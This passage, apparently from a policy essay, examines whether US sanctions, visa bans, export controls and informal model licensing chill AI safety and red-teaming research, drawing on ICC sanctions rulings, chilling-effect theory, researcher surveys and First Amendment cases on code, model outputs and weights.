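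Twelve days after Torresen's ruling, Judge Jesse Furman granted Rona and Davis a permanent injunction in *Rona v. Trump* (2025). The government had argued that the order did not restrict protected speech, citing an OFAC web page that says the office does not sanction people for such speech. Furman answered that free speech cannot depend on officials' promises to use a law responsibly. The government also undercut its argument by conceding that the order might forbid a legal brief written at Khan's request.

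The government's better argument was that sanctions work by isolating a person, and that a prosecutor who can still get expert help on most of his cases is under less pressure to drop the others. Furman replied that this reasoning would let a president ban any speech to discourage someone's conduct. He also distinguished *Holder*, the terrorist-training case, where the Supreme Court had relied on findings by Congress and a sworn statement from the government that even peaceful help furthers violence. Furman found no comparable evidence behind the ICC order.

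The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rona v. Trump* lists the New York case as closed after a final judgment on 18 August 2025. The judgment protected only Rona and Davis, so other Americans could cite Furman's reasoning but had no court order protecting them.

Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor who leads the ICC's Darfur investigations, sued in May 2025. The Treasury gave him a licence to continue his work little more than a week later, so no court ruled on his claim. OFAC's web page advises people with such concerns to contact the office, but two advocacy groups, Democracy for the Arab World Now and Taxpayer Alliance Against Genocide, say they asked whether their planned work was lawful and got no reply.

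Those two groups sued in July 2026 and obtained the broadest ruling so far. In October Furman blocked the government from enforcing the services ban against them. On 23 November he extended the protection to anyone who provides or receives speech-based services, according to Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC*. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that judges should generally protect only the parties before them. Furman reasoned that this did not rule out wider relief when a law is overbroad, meaning it forbids too much protected speech compared with what it may legitimately forbid.

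The judge gave the parties until 1 December to propose wording for the final order (JNS, *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*). The government may still appeal, and its best argument is probably that the injunction should not cover people who never sued. The injunction leaves the rest of the sanctions in place, so an American may send a sanctioned ICC judge a legal analysis but not money.

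### Why the sanctioned people have done worse

On the same day, Furman ruled against three ICC judges who had challenged their own sanctions. They described being on the list as "tantamount to the financial death penalty", because they could no longer use credit cards or ordinary banking services. *Judge Refuses To Block Trump's Sanctions On ICC Judges Who Targeted US* (Fredly, 2026) reports that Furman refused a preliminary injunction and dismissed all their claims except that the decision to sanction them was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. He thought the sanctions were a regrettable break with American tradition, or at least that some people would see them that way, but wrote that he was "not free to second-guess" them.

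The two rulings are consistent because they concern different people's rights. The advocacy groups were defending their own speech as Americans, while the judges were asking Furman to overturn a foreign policy decision that Congress had given the president broad power to make.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned UN special rapporteur Francesca Albanese in July 2025 over what he called "illegitimate and shameful efforts" to prompt ICC action against American and Israeli officials. UN rules prevent her from suing in her own name, so her husband and their daughter, who is a US citizen, brought the case, *Cali v. Trump*. On 13 May 2026 Judge Richard Leon held that the sanctions probably violated Albanese's free speech rights, and the Treasury took her off the list a week later.

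Albanese was back on the sanctions list before the end of the month, after the federal appeals court in Washington suspended Leon's ruling, according to Daily Sabah's *US reimposes sanctions on UN expert Francesca Albanese*. In June the court kept the sanctions in force until it decides the appeal. According to Israel National News' *US appeals court reinstates sanctions on anti-Israel UN envoy Francesca Albanese*, the court did not rule on whether the sanctions are lawful, but two of the judges signalled that the free speech claim might fail because Albanese is a foreigner who spoke abroad.

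The government's main argument is that the First Amendment doesn't protect Albanese's speech abroad. JNS's *First Amendment doesn't protect Albanese's overseas speech, Trump admin says* quotes its September brief, which describes her as "a foreign citizen living outside the United States". If the appeals court agrees, a sanctioned foreigner abroad will be able to make little use of the First Amendment, while Americans who want to work with her may still rely on it. Their protection would be of limited help to her. The four organisations behind another challenge, filed in August 2026, say that banks and technology companies outside the United States have also refused to serve sanctioned people, for fear of losing access to the American financial system.

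### Visa bans on people accused of censorship

The State Department has also restricted visas for people whose work is closer to AI safety research. In May 2025 Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom the government accuses of censoring Americans. In December he applied the policy to five people, including European campaigners and researchers who work on online harm. According to Law & Crime, two of them led organisations that belong to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and advocacy organisations.

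In a statement quoted by The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, Rubio called the people he was barring "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex". He said the president's foreign policy rejects violations of American sovereignty, including extraterritorial "overreach by foreign censors targeting American speech". The concern has some basis, because a foreign regulator can press an American platform to delete posts that are legal in the United States, and the platform may find it easiest to delete them for everyone. Governments also have wide freedom to choose which foreigners to admit.

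The Coalition sued on 9 March 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, represented by lawyers from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute and the non-profit Protect Democracy. It argues that the policy covers far more than foreign officials. According to Hoodline (2026), the complaint cites internal guidance that tells consular officers to scrutinise applicants' work on misinformation, content moderation, and trust and safety (keeping abuse off online platforms). A university researcher who measures how often a platform removes threats could attract that scrutiny without asking anyone to delete a post.

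The Coalition argues that the policy punishes people for their viewpoints and is too vague, and that the government adopted it in breach of administrative law. It also argues that its American members have a right to hear from and associate with their foreign colleagues, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. This claim matters most for foreigners who are still abroad, because it does not depend on whether they have First Amendment rights. It resembles the claims that succeeded in the ICC cases. The important difference is that the ICC order threatened Americans with prison for helping a sanctioned person, whereas the visa policy leaves them free to talk to a barred colleague.

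In May 2026, the latest step reported by Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026), the government asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying the Coalition had suffered no injury. The government described the policy as targeting foreigners who help other governments censor Americans and American technology companies. If officials kept to that description, most academic researchers would have little to fear. The dispute is largely about whether studying or advising on harmful content counts as helping to censor it.

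### How far this applies to AI safety researchers

The United States is not publicly known to have sanctioned or barred anyone for AI safety research. The people sanctioned under the ICC order include no AI researchers, and the visa bans of December 2025 concerned online platforms. Visa refusals are normally confidential, so an unreported case is possible.

The ICC order matters to AI researchers because the plaintiffs' work closely resembles theirs, although the order could not apply to a researcher who has nothing to do with the court. An American red-teamer who trains a foreign colleague, sends her evidence or helps write her guidelines is doing what Davis and Smith did for the ICC. If OFAC sanctioned that colleague, the American would face the same question about which kinds of help count as services.

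A safety researcher who challenged a ban on helping a sanctioned person might have a harder time in court than the ICC plaintiffs did. They won mainly because the government had banned help with cases that did not threaten Americans. If OFAC sanctioned an AI engineer for building hacking tools for a foreign army, the government could argue, as it did in *Holder*, that any technical help makes the engineer more useful to that army, and it might have intelligence reports to support this. Advice on how to make a model refuse dangerous requests would be easier to defend than advice on how to make it more reliable.

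Some of the help that AI researchers give each other is less clearly speech than the legal advice, evidence and training that the ICC rulings protect. Lending a sanctioned colleague time on a university's computers looks more like supplying a resource. Running tests for her and sending back the results would fall somewhere in between.

| | Colleague on the SDN List | Colleague under a visa ban only |
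|---|---|---|
| An American pays her or lends her computing power | Unlawful without a licence | The ban does not forbid it |
| An American trains or advises her | May be a prohibited service, though the First Amendment may protect it | The ban does not forbid it |
| She checks an American's code for free | May count as receiving a service from her | The ban does not forbid it |
| She joins a laboratory in the United States | Usually impossible | Impossible while the ban lasts |

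The visa policy is a more immediate risk for some AI researchers because their work overlaps with its subject, content moderation. They test, for example, whether a chatbot produces racist abuse or false claims about elections. A consular officer following the guidance described in the complaint could reasonably ask about that work, and about any advice the applicant had given to European regulators. Testing whether a chatbot helps with a cyberattack should raise fewer questions.

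One of Francesca Albanese's reports named Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir among companies that it said were helping Israel's occupation. In JNS's *US appeals court reinstates sanctions against Francesca Albanese*, Rubio complains of her "threatening letters" to major American companies and her calls for the ICC to investigate them. His specific legal ground for sanctioning her was her effort to prompt ICC prosecutions, and criticising an AI developer's safeguards would not normally give him that ground. But a foreign researcher who asks a court or regulator abroad to act against an American developer may still have reason for caution, because Rubio also counted Albanese's letters to companies against her.

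In the invented team, the Canadian researcher and the Chinese student both depend on visas. If the State Department revoked the student's visa and she went home to Beijing, the lab head could still discuss prompts and general findings with her, but sharing the files of new exploits with her would now be an export to China.

If OFAC then put her on the SDN List, the head of the lab would have to stop paying her and ask a lawyer whether finishing their joint paper counted as a service. The ICC rulings would give the lawyer good arguments, but the injunctions apply only to penalties under the ICC order, so they would not protect either woman.

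## What a chilling effect is and what evidence shows one

A chilling effect usually means that someone gives up lawful activity for fear of legal consequences. Lisa Davis's case fits this definition. She cancelled a podcast appearance because the prosecutor she advised was under US sanctions, and a judge later barred the government from punishing her for such speech. Anyone who claims a chilling effect has to show that the activity was lawful, that the person would otherwise have gone ahead, and that fear of the law stopped them. The last two points are hard to prove because the activity never took place.

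### Losses with other causes

Some research stops because the law validly forbids it. A researcher who withholds an unpublished technique from Zhipu because she has no licence is doing what BIS wants. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) calls this "benign deterrence" and distinguishes it from the "invidious" chilling of protected activity. Similarly, if a team abandons a test that actually needs a licence because the licence would come too late, the loss is a direct effect of the rule. That may be a good reason to speed up licensing, but the team has not been deterred from lawful work.

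Research can also stop because a supplier withdraws its product. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, American testers lost access to a model that the Commerce Department had not forbidden them to use, though they may have been willing to continue testing it. A survey that counted their abandoned projects as chilled research would overstate how much fear the order caused.

Caution by institutions that misread the law is harder to classify. NeurIPS briefly excluded some authors because its organisers feared penalties, though the authors themselves had no such fear. Organisations, like individuals, can give up lawful activity out of fear. Whether this counts as a chilling effect depends largely on whether the law was unclear. NeurIPS's original ban was a plain mistake, but its continuing refusal to review papers from SDN institutions is closer to a chilling effect because the law on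 that point is unsettled.

### Why error and uncertainty deter lawful speech

According to *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022), the phrase "chilling effect" came into American law after the Second World War, and the Supreme Court used the idea against several anti-communist statutes. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case, Justice William Brennan reasoned that if critics of officials must guarantee that everything they say is true, some will keep quiet even when they are right, because they doubt they can prove it in court or fear the expense of trying. He wrote that they "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

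Schauer treated the chilling effect as a problem of decisions under risk. Courts can misjudge facts and misread rules, so a person who knows her conduct is lawful still has to allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise. A vague rule raises that chance, and a heavy penalty does her more harm if the court is wrong. She must also pay for a defence, even if she wins. If these risks outweigh what she gains by speaking, she stays silent, even though the rule was not meant to restrict her speech.

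Policinski's *Chilling Effect* explains that Justice Elena Kagan gave a similar list in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about threats. Speakers may fear that they have misjudged where the legal line is, that the legal system will err, or that they will have to pay for lawyers. An AI tester with a folder of transcripts could have all three fears about the EAR's definition of technology.

Courts and officials will sometimes make mistakes, and rules that punish harmless speech less often usually let more harmful speech go unpunished. Schauer thought speech valuable enough that the law should favour protecting it. That preference is easier to defend for libel than for a working exploit or an unpublished method of producing a pathogen, because a newspaper can correct a false story but nobody can recall a method once it has spread. The government can therefore reasonably argue that national-security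 rules should favour restriction.

Penney doubts that people calculate as Schauer assumed. He cites many psychological experiments in which they don't, and research showing that people often don't know what the law says. One review of studies found that the deterrent effects of criminal punishment were "modest to negligible". If criminal punishment deters so little, a rule on deemed exports may not deter many computer scientists. But a university has an export office whose job is to know the rules, and that office may do the calculating for a researcher who has never read them.

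Penney argues that chilling effects occur because people who are unsure what is allowed conform to what others seem to expect of them. He predicts a stronger effect when the threat is more personal. If he is right, a letter to one developer or sanctions on one colleague would frighten researchers more than a regulation that applies to everybody. Conformity would also change what people write. A team might publish its paper but leave out the attack that worked best, and a count of abandoned projects would not show that omission.

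### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer opens an unreleased model to outside testers for three weeks. A small non-profit and a large laboratory both want to test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, and each has a foreign specialist on its team. The test needs no licence, but neither organisation can be sure of that.

| Invented figure | Small non-profit | Large laboratory |
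|---|---|---|
| Value of the test to the organisation | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance of a government inquiry | 2% | 2% |
| Legal fees if there is an inquiry | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Chance that an inquiry ends in a mistaken penalty | 10% | 10% |
| Size of the penalty | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Legal advice beforehand | $20,000 | $2,000 of staff time |
| Financial reserves | $80,000 | $50 million |
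| Wait for a licence | 30 days | None, as it already holds one |

Each organisation faces a 2% chance of an inquiry that would cost $150,000 in legal fees, which averages out to $3,000. The chance of a mistaken penalty is 10% of that 2%, or one in 500, and adds another $600 on average. The test is worth $30,000, far more than the combined $3,600, so on these averages alone we would expect both organisations to go ahead.

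The non-profit's directors see it differently and drop the test, even though it is lawful. An inquiry would cost the non-profit $150,000 even if it were cleared, and it has only $80,000, so running the test would mean accepting a one-in-fifty chance of closing down. A lawyer's opinion would use up two-thirds of the test's value and would not prevent an inquiry. The directors could apply to BIS, but the answer would arrive nine days after the testing window closed.

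The laboratory can pay for an inquiry without much trouble. Its own lawyers check the plan, its existing licence covers the foreign specialist, and the team starts on the first day.

Halving the penalty would lower the average cost by only $300, which wouldn't change the directors' minds. A reliable answer from BIS within a week would still leave them two weeks for testing. Insurance that covered a legal defence would also help, because the fees alone could force the organisation to close.

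The public may lose more than either organisation takes into account. The non-profit's directors weigh the legal risk against their own $30,000, even if their testing would have found a flaw that later costs other people millions. Little is lost if the laboratory finds the same flaw, but it might not, because outside testers sometimes try things that larger teams have not thought of.

### What security researchers report

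Most of the measured evidence is about people who look for flaws in ordinary software. Their work is similar enough to red-teaming for this evidence to be useful, although the threats they describe come mainly from companies.

Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues surveyed over 100 third-party vulnerability researchers online for *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017). Almost a quarter had experienced legal threats or legal action over their work. Doe and Whittaker found a higher rate in *Under Pressure* (2026), a pilot survey of 90 security researchers and 22 journalists conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. They report that 69% had faced a legal threat in one place and about half in another, possibly because the higher figure includes threats to respondents' employers. They also advertised the survey openly, so people who had been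 threatened may have been more likely to respond. The two surveys therefore do not show that threats have become more common since 2017.

Researchers who receive a legal threat do not always give in to it. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 63% of those who had received one did not retract or change their work, which is substantial evidence against the idea that legal pressure usually silences researchers. But 44% of all respondents, including some who had never received a threat, said that fear of threats had affected their work. This figure is closer to what Schauer described, though it cannot measure fear of the law alone because the survey also covered threats from criminals.

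Interviews give a better idea of what people give up. In *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had dealt with legal risk, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The 36 discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that some had abandoned projects, withheld findings or avoided whole areas of research, while others had carried on. Because all 36 had already experienced legal risk, the study shows how researchers respond to it but cannot show how many it affects.

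One response was to find flaws and stockpile them without telling anyone. A researcher who had done this said that a stranger offered a large sum for the collection and for silence. The researcher was tempted but refused. An AI tester who stockpiles jailbreaks could also create an export problem, because any technology in them would not count as published.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues met the same kind of caution while setting up their study, for which they needed established researchers to ask 75 companies for permission to test their products. Three researchers agreed to do this and then withdrew, two of them because they feared that companies would retaliate. The sample is tiny, but a changed decision is better evidence of deterrence than a general statement of concern. However, the researchers or their staff often dealt with manufacturers, and companies funded some of their projects,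 so they may have feared losing that support more than legal action.

These studies offer little direct support for the claim that sanctions or export rules deter research. Park and Thomas's participants raised contract law far more often than any other risk, followed by the US anti-hacking statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, defamation, the UK's anti-hacking statute and fraud. Sanctions and export controls were not among the leading concerns, even though lawyers had warned about them for years. *The Legal Risks of Security Research* (Schneier, 2020) notes that a 2020 legal guide for security researchers listed export controls on cryptography among the risks.

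Researchers may seldom mention export rules because the rules seldom affect their work. A person who tests a home router for flaws and reports them to its American maker has little reason to think about the Entity List. Researchers may also not know about the rules, in which case they might break them but would not be deterred by them. A company that dislikes a paper can send its author an angry letter, but BIS mostly deals with the institution's export office, so a researcher whose university quietly advises against a project may remember the university as the obstacle.

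### Scientists of Chinese descent after the China Initiative

The best evidence on how fear of the federal government affects scientists comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), it mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin over research-integrity issues, especially failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions on federal grant applications. The department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen, including Gang Chen, though it dropped all charges against him a year later. His case alarmed many colleagues and led to the founding of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a non-profit that promotes openness and equality in universities.

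The department dropped the Initiative's name in early 2022, after scientists and civil-rights groups accused it of ethnic profiling. *Caught in the Crossfire* reports a survey of scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Fear and anxiety led some of them to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. The survey shows that a fairly small number of prosecutions can worry many people who have done nothing wrong.

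The survey is less informative about export rules. Scientists can reduce the risk of making a mistake on a grant form by not applying, but the EAR apply regardless of who funds the work. Someone who stops seeking federal money may also continue the same research with other funding. Some of the fear was also benign, since researchers who hid a foreign affiliation from a funder had good reason to be afraid.

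The survey's findings matter most for mixed-nationality teams. Schauer's account concerns what a person does, but many of the scientists surveyed believed their origin had put them at risk. A Chinese doctoral student may therefore avoid a shared folder of exploits that License Exception ACE allows her to read, while her American supervisor, who has read the same rule, may open it without hesitation.

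### Money, contracts and closed models

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* (2025) covers people who study technology companies, including social media platforms. Funding was the greatest constraint for 85% of respondents, and 60% faced barriers to the data they needed, according to TechBullion. Nearly 70% reported personal or professional risks, which included harassment, surveillance, and legal threats. The figures do not separately count problems caused by sanctions or export rules.

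The Coalition drew on its own members' experiences. It campaigns for more support for them and later sued over the visa policy on alleged censorship, so it has an interest in showing that researchers are under pressure. But it published the report in August 2025, before the visa bans that December and before its own lawsuit, so neither can explain the results. The funding figure also weakens the claim that the law is to blame for most lost research, because a non-profit with no money cannot run a test, however clear the rules are.

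Contracts and closed access probably hinder AI testers more than export rules do. The researchers who signed the 2024 safe-harbour letter wanted protection from the companies. When OpenAI asked the government for relief from export rules, it named no test that the rules had stopped.

Outside testing has continued under the present rules. US government evaluators tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after BIS put the company on the Entity List, and private groups attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The Law Reform Institute tested whether American models would give out ITAR-controlled information. These examples show that export law has not deterred everyone. They are weaker evidence about small teams, because government evaluators have official backing and the institute had the help of an ITAR expert. A list of completed tests also leaves out tests that researchers dropped.

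The causes are also hard to separate, because export rules can affect researchers through the restrictions companies set. A developer that worries about deemed exports may admit only American testers or require all testers to keep results secret. A Canadian researcher who cannot join will probably blame the developer's terms if a survey asks what stopped her. Surveys may therefore overstate the effect of contracts and understate the effect of export rules. The opposite error is also possible, since a developer that never wanted outside testing can use export law as an excuse to refuse it.

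Records of what researchers do would be better evidence than another survey of their worries. Penney points to studies that found changes in Wikipedia use and Google searches after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. A similar study could compare all-American teams with mixed-nationality teams before and after June 2026. Both lost access to Fable 5 and regained it on 1 July, but only the mixed teams had to fear that another such order would cut off some of their members. If the mixed teams then tested American models less than the all-American teams, and funding and visa problems could not explain the gap, that would be good evidence of a chilling effect.

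Courts have not settled how much evidence of this kind a challenger needs. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, finds that the Supreme Court has struck down some laws solely because they might deter speech and dismissed the same concern in other cases, without ever setting out a test. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), six justices struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state their major donors' names. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had not required proof that the rule actually burdened the plaintiffs or a substantial proportion of the people it affected.

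## Free speech, prior restraint and overbreadth

Evidence that researchers have held back work helps them in court only if the First Amendment covers that work. The amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech", which judges read to include writing, pictures and some conduct. One safety test can produce a paper, prompts, code and the model's answers, and a judge may treat each differently.

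### What counts as speech

A published report has the strongest claim to free speech protection. Scientific writing is speech, and a report that criticises a company's safeguards also contributes to public debate. The government's best argument for stopping publication concerns the rare report that readers could follow as instructions. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used only public sources. The government dropped the case that autumn after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the judge's order.

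A tester who shows a colleague a prompt she wrote is plainly communicating. Typing it into a model is different, because no person reads it. The government could compare this to typing a command that deletes a file. The command consists of words, but a law against deleting other people's files does not restrict speech. The tester could answer that she sends the prompt to learn something and tell others, much as a reporter asks questions. That answer is more convincing for a question in plain English than for a string of characters that a program generated to get past a filter.

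For evaluation code, the main precedents are three cases from the 1990s about encryption software, which the government then controlled as a munition. The first, recounted in a Lawfare essay, involved Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share the source code or the academic paper that described it. He sued, and the district court held that both were speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed 2–1 in May 1999. Lawyers still quote the panel's opinion, but it is not binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

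Philip Karn, an engineer, had less success in court. The State Department let him export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in it, but not a disk with the same code. In 1996 a judge in Washington assumed that the code on the disk was speech but still rejected Karn's claim. The judge reasoned that the government was restricting the code because of what it could do on a computer abroad, not because of any idea in it. An appeals court later sent the case back without deciding the speech question, because responsibility for encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department.

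Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that national security can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to the trial judge. *Junger* is now the best authority for a tester who shares a script that grades a model's answers. It is less helpful to a tester who shares a program that launches exploits, since the government would be worried about its effects on other people's computers.

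A model's answer is harder to classify because nobody composed it. Salib (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that such answers are not protected speech because they express neither the developer's views nor the user's. A chatbot can produce almost any text, including ideas that neither of them has thought of or agrees with. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject. The essay still accepts that some laws on AI outputs could be unconstitutional.

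The best argument for protecting a tester's access to model output is that the tester could claim a First Amendment right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court recognized that right when it struck down a law requiring Americans to ask the post office for mail it classed as foreign communist propaganda. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she accepted that the developer could invoke its users' First Amendment rights.

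A tester who selects forty answers, arranges them and comments on them has a stronger First Amendment claim than one who only saves them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) confirmed that the First Amendment protects an edited compilation of other people's speech. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that this protection extends to choices a person leaves to a machine. She asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. A tester avoids that problem by reading and selecting the answers herself, but may not if she has a second model do it.

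Model weights look less like speech than source code does, because a programmer can read code to see how its author solved a problem, but nobody can read the billions of numbers a training run produces. The Lawfare essay on Bernstein argues against treating weights as speech. But researchers exchange weights to study them and to show each other what a training method does, and the Sixth Circuit protected source code for a similar reason. Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE, adds in Eternally Radical Idea's *The online ‘safety’ trap* that a model reflects its developer's choices about training, design and guardrails. No appeals court is known to have ruled on weights.

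Access to a model, on its own, has the weakest First Amendment claim, because a researcher who can't log in loses a tool but isn't stopped from saying anything in particular. Salib thinks that rules on tools for speaking deserve some First Amendment review, though less than rules on speech itself. The Supreme Court protected such tools in 1983, when it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. Lukianoff similarly says that models help people gather, create and share information. But the Minnesota tax singled out the press, while people also use Fable 5 for work such as writing payroll software, so the government could call a limit on access an ordinary product rule.

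Justice Barrett noted in *Moody* that foreigners and foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights. Zhipu therefore has no constitutional right to send its weights to the United States, and an American who wanted them would have to rely on her own right to receive them.

### Content-based and content-neutral rules

Karn lost even though the judge assumed that his disk contained speech. The outcome of such a case often depends on how strictly the court reviews the rule, which depends on why the rule restricts speech.

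| Kind of rule | Example | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based: restricts speech because of its subject or message | A ban on describing jailbreaks | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest (strict scrutiny) |
| Content-neutral: restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its message | A limit on loudspeakers at night | The rule serves an important interest and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) |
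| General rule on commerce that affects speech incidentally | A wage law that also covers newspapers | Usually just a reasonable basis |

Export rules on information are hard to classify as content-based or content-neutral. Challengers can call them content-based because an official has to read a file to learn whether it contains controlled technology, which depends on what the file would help someone make. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* supports this argument. The government won that case, but the Supreme Court reviewed the ban more strictly because it depended on what the speakers taught. The government can reply, as it did to Karn, that it restricts a file only because of what a foreign army could build with it, regardless of the ideas it contains. It can also cite *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at a foreign company's control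 of an app.

Both descriptions of the export rules are accurate. The challengers' description fits best when the file is a written explanation of why a safeguard fails, and the government's when the file is a working exploit that a recipient can run without understanding it.

Commentators disagree about AI rules in the same way. A Lawfare essay that favours strict scrutiny for rules on language models says lawmakers should specify whether they are regulating a system's inputs, its outputs, its algorithms or the model itself. Following that advice would have improved the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. The order named two whole models and applied regardless of what the user wanted to ask, so it looks content-neutral, but it also blocked a great deal of harmless use.

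### Licences before speech

A licence requirement is a prior restraint if it makes people get an official's permission before they speak. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishments that come afterwards. A person prosecuted for publishing has already spoken, and prosecutors have to persuade a jury to convict her, whereas an official can keep a licence applicant silent by not deciding on her application.

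The leading case on such delays, *Freedman v. Maryland*, concerned film censorship. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case, Maryland was one of only four states that still censored films in 1962. Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, refused to submit the French film *Revenge at Daybreak* to the censors. They would have had no objection to the film, but he was challenging the procedure, which allowed indefinite delay.

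In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a film exhibitor, reaffirmed the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints, and set three conditions for film licensing systems. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Any restraint before a court rules may only preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest time that sound judicial procedure allows. The exhibitor must also be able to get a prompt final decision from a judge. In Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack (1968), the Court held that Chicago's film ordinance allowed too much delay, because its administrative steps took 50 to 57 days before anyone went to court.

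BIS's licensing system would fail these conditions. Its regulations allow up to 90 days to decide an application or send it to the president, and BIS never has to ask a judge to uphold a refusal. In June, Lutnick gave Anthropic no reasons. Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic! Satanologist stress-tests the First Amendment!* (2026) called Lutnick's order a prior restraint or licensing system because Anthropic needed the government's approval to operate "expressive systems". Lukianoff conceded that officials might have had good reasons, but objected that the public could not judge them.

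The government's first answer is that the *Freedman* conditions do not apply, because a licence to export a model, like a licence to export a machine tool, is not a prior restraint unless the model is speech. Its second answer, which would work even if the model were speech, relies on *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). The Supreme Court held there that a city may require permits for large events in its parks without meeting the *Freedman* conditions, because the permit rule was content-neutral. A content-neutral permit system needs only clear standards for officials and a way to challenge their decisions in court. The dispute over whether export rules are content-based therefore also affects how quickly BIS has to act.

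A lack of clear standards may still be a problem for BIS. In *Broadrick v. Oklahoma*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts have let people challenge an entire licensing law when it gave officials power over expression without any standards to guide them. An is-informed letter rests on little more than BIS's view that a risk is "unacceptable". But the cases the Court described involved permits for expressive activity, while BIS mostly licenses equipment and industrial know-how.

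### Vagle's proposal for licensing weights

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections even before courts settle the question.

Under the *Freedman* safeguards, the licensing office could have a fixed number of days to examine a model, after which it would have to let the developer publish the weights or ask a judge to stop the release. In court, the office would have to prove the danger. Such a system would be more likely to survive if a court later held that weights are speech. Independent testers would also benefit, since open-weight models are the ones they can study without a company's permission.

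The case for some review is serious. In a 2024 report on open weights, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecoms and information policy, listed government approval before release among the options. Supporters of restrictions told the agency that they could keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons and stop rival countries from building on advanced American models. The NTIA recommended monitoring the risks and did not call for immediate restrictions.

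Supporters of strict review may object that short deadlines suit films better than model weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An office that acts too late therefore can't recall them, whereas a film censor's delay lets an objectionable film run for a few weeks. *Freedman* partly answers this objection, because the deadline only forces the government to go to court promptly, and a judge can keep the restraint in place while the case is heard.

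The burden of proof is a more difficult problem. A judge can watch a film before ruling on it, but judging a model's danger requires predicting what strangers will do with it, and the best evidence may be classified. If the government had to prove that a disaster was likely, it might lose cases where the probability is low but the harm would be grave. Lawmakers could set a lower standard of proof for the most dangerous abilities, but that would weaken the protection Vagle wants.

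Other critics oppose licensing open weights under any procedure. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that users quickly modify published models, so a federal test of the original could be out of date within days and give people false confidence. This is a good argument against relying on one test, but a weaker one against blocking the release of a model that is already dangerous.

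Free-speech advocates might reject Vagle's proposal for fear that a fair procedure would make licensing respectable, but they have less reason to do so now that the government controls some releases without any published procedure. In May 2026 the blogger thezvi reported in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the White House had refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos, and that Anthropic had complied. He thought formal approval of the most powerful models could be justified, but feared that informal vetoes would favour companies with connections. By October the administration had a framework for reviewing models but had not published it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing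 models with foreign governments. A published deadline and a judge would be a clear improvement on that arrangement, even for a developer that would prefer no licensing at all.

### How courts test a rule for overbreadth

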